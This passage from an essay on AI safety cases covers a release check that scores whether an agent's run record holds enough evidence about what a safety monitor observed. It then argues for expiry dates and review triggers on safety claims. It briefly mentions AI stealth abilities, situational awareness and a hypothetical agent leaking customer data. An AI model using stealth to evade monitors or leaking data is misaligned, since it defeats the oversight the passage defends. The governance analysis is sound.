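The team also has to keep enough evidence for somebody to check the result. Solozobov proposes making this a condition of release, and demonstrates it on two artificial records of an AI agent's run. The check blocked the original record, which scored 0.542 out of 1 for sufficiency. It passed a version that had more information about what the safety monitor had observed and scored 0.667. A passing score means the record contains enough information to examine the decision, not that the agent behaved safely, though a green light on a dashboard could easily give that impression.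 Developers could also learn to fill in the fields that the check counts without recording anything more useful.

### Dates and triggers

Every claim in a safety document could have a date, an expiry date and a list of events that would require a review. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that developers justify how long a safety case remains valid and describe what behaviour would invalidate it. They point out that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a model more useful. A developer may therefore be working to add abilities that its safety case relies on the model not having.

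Expiry dates alone wouldn't account for sudden changes. A claim that an agent can't leak customers' data may hold for six months, or for only two days if someone gives the agent access to email. It would help if claims also expired when the system gets a new tool or further training, when an incident occurs that the document had called unlikely, or when a test score rises above a stated level.

People also have to remember the triggers while they are busy with other work. *Remembering fraud in the future* describes an experiment that encouraged auditors to plan in detail when and how they would consider fraud during later testing. This increased their attention to fraud, though the effect depended on how important they thought the task was. For a developer, a specific plan such as "if anyone gives the agent a new tool, Priya reruns the data-leak test before it goes live" is likely to work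 better than a general promise such as "we will review this document regularly".

Software could enforce some triggers by marking a claim as expired when someone changes the model or its permissions. The engineer who clears the mark might just enter a new date, as the Ontario nurses ticked boxes to avoid an error report. Requiring a new test result for each renewal would make this harder but cost more, so a company would probably have to limit the rule to the few claims its release decision depends on.
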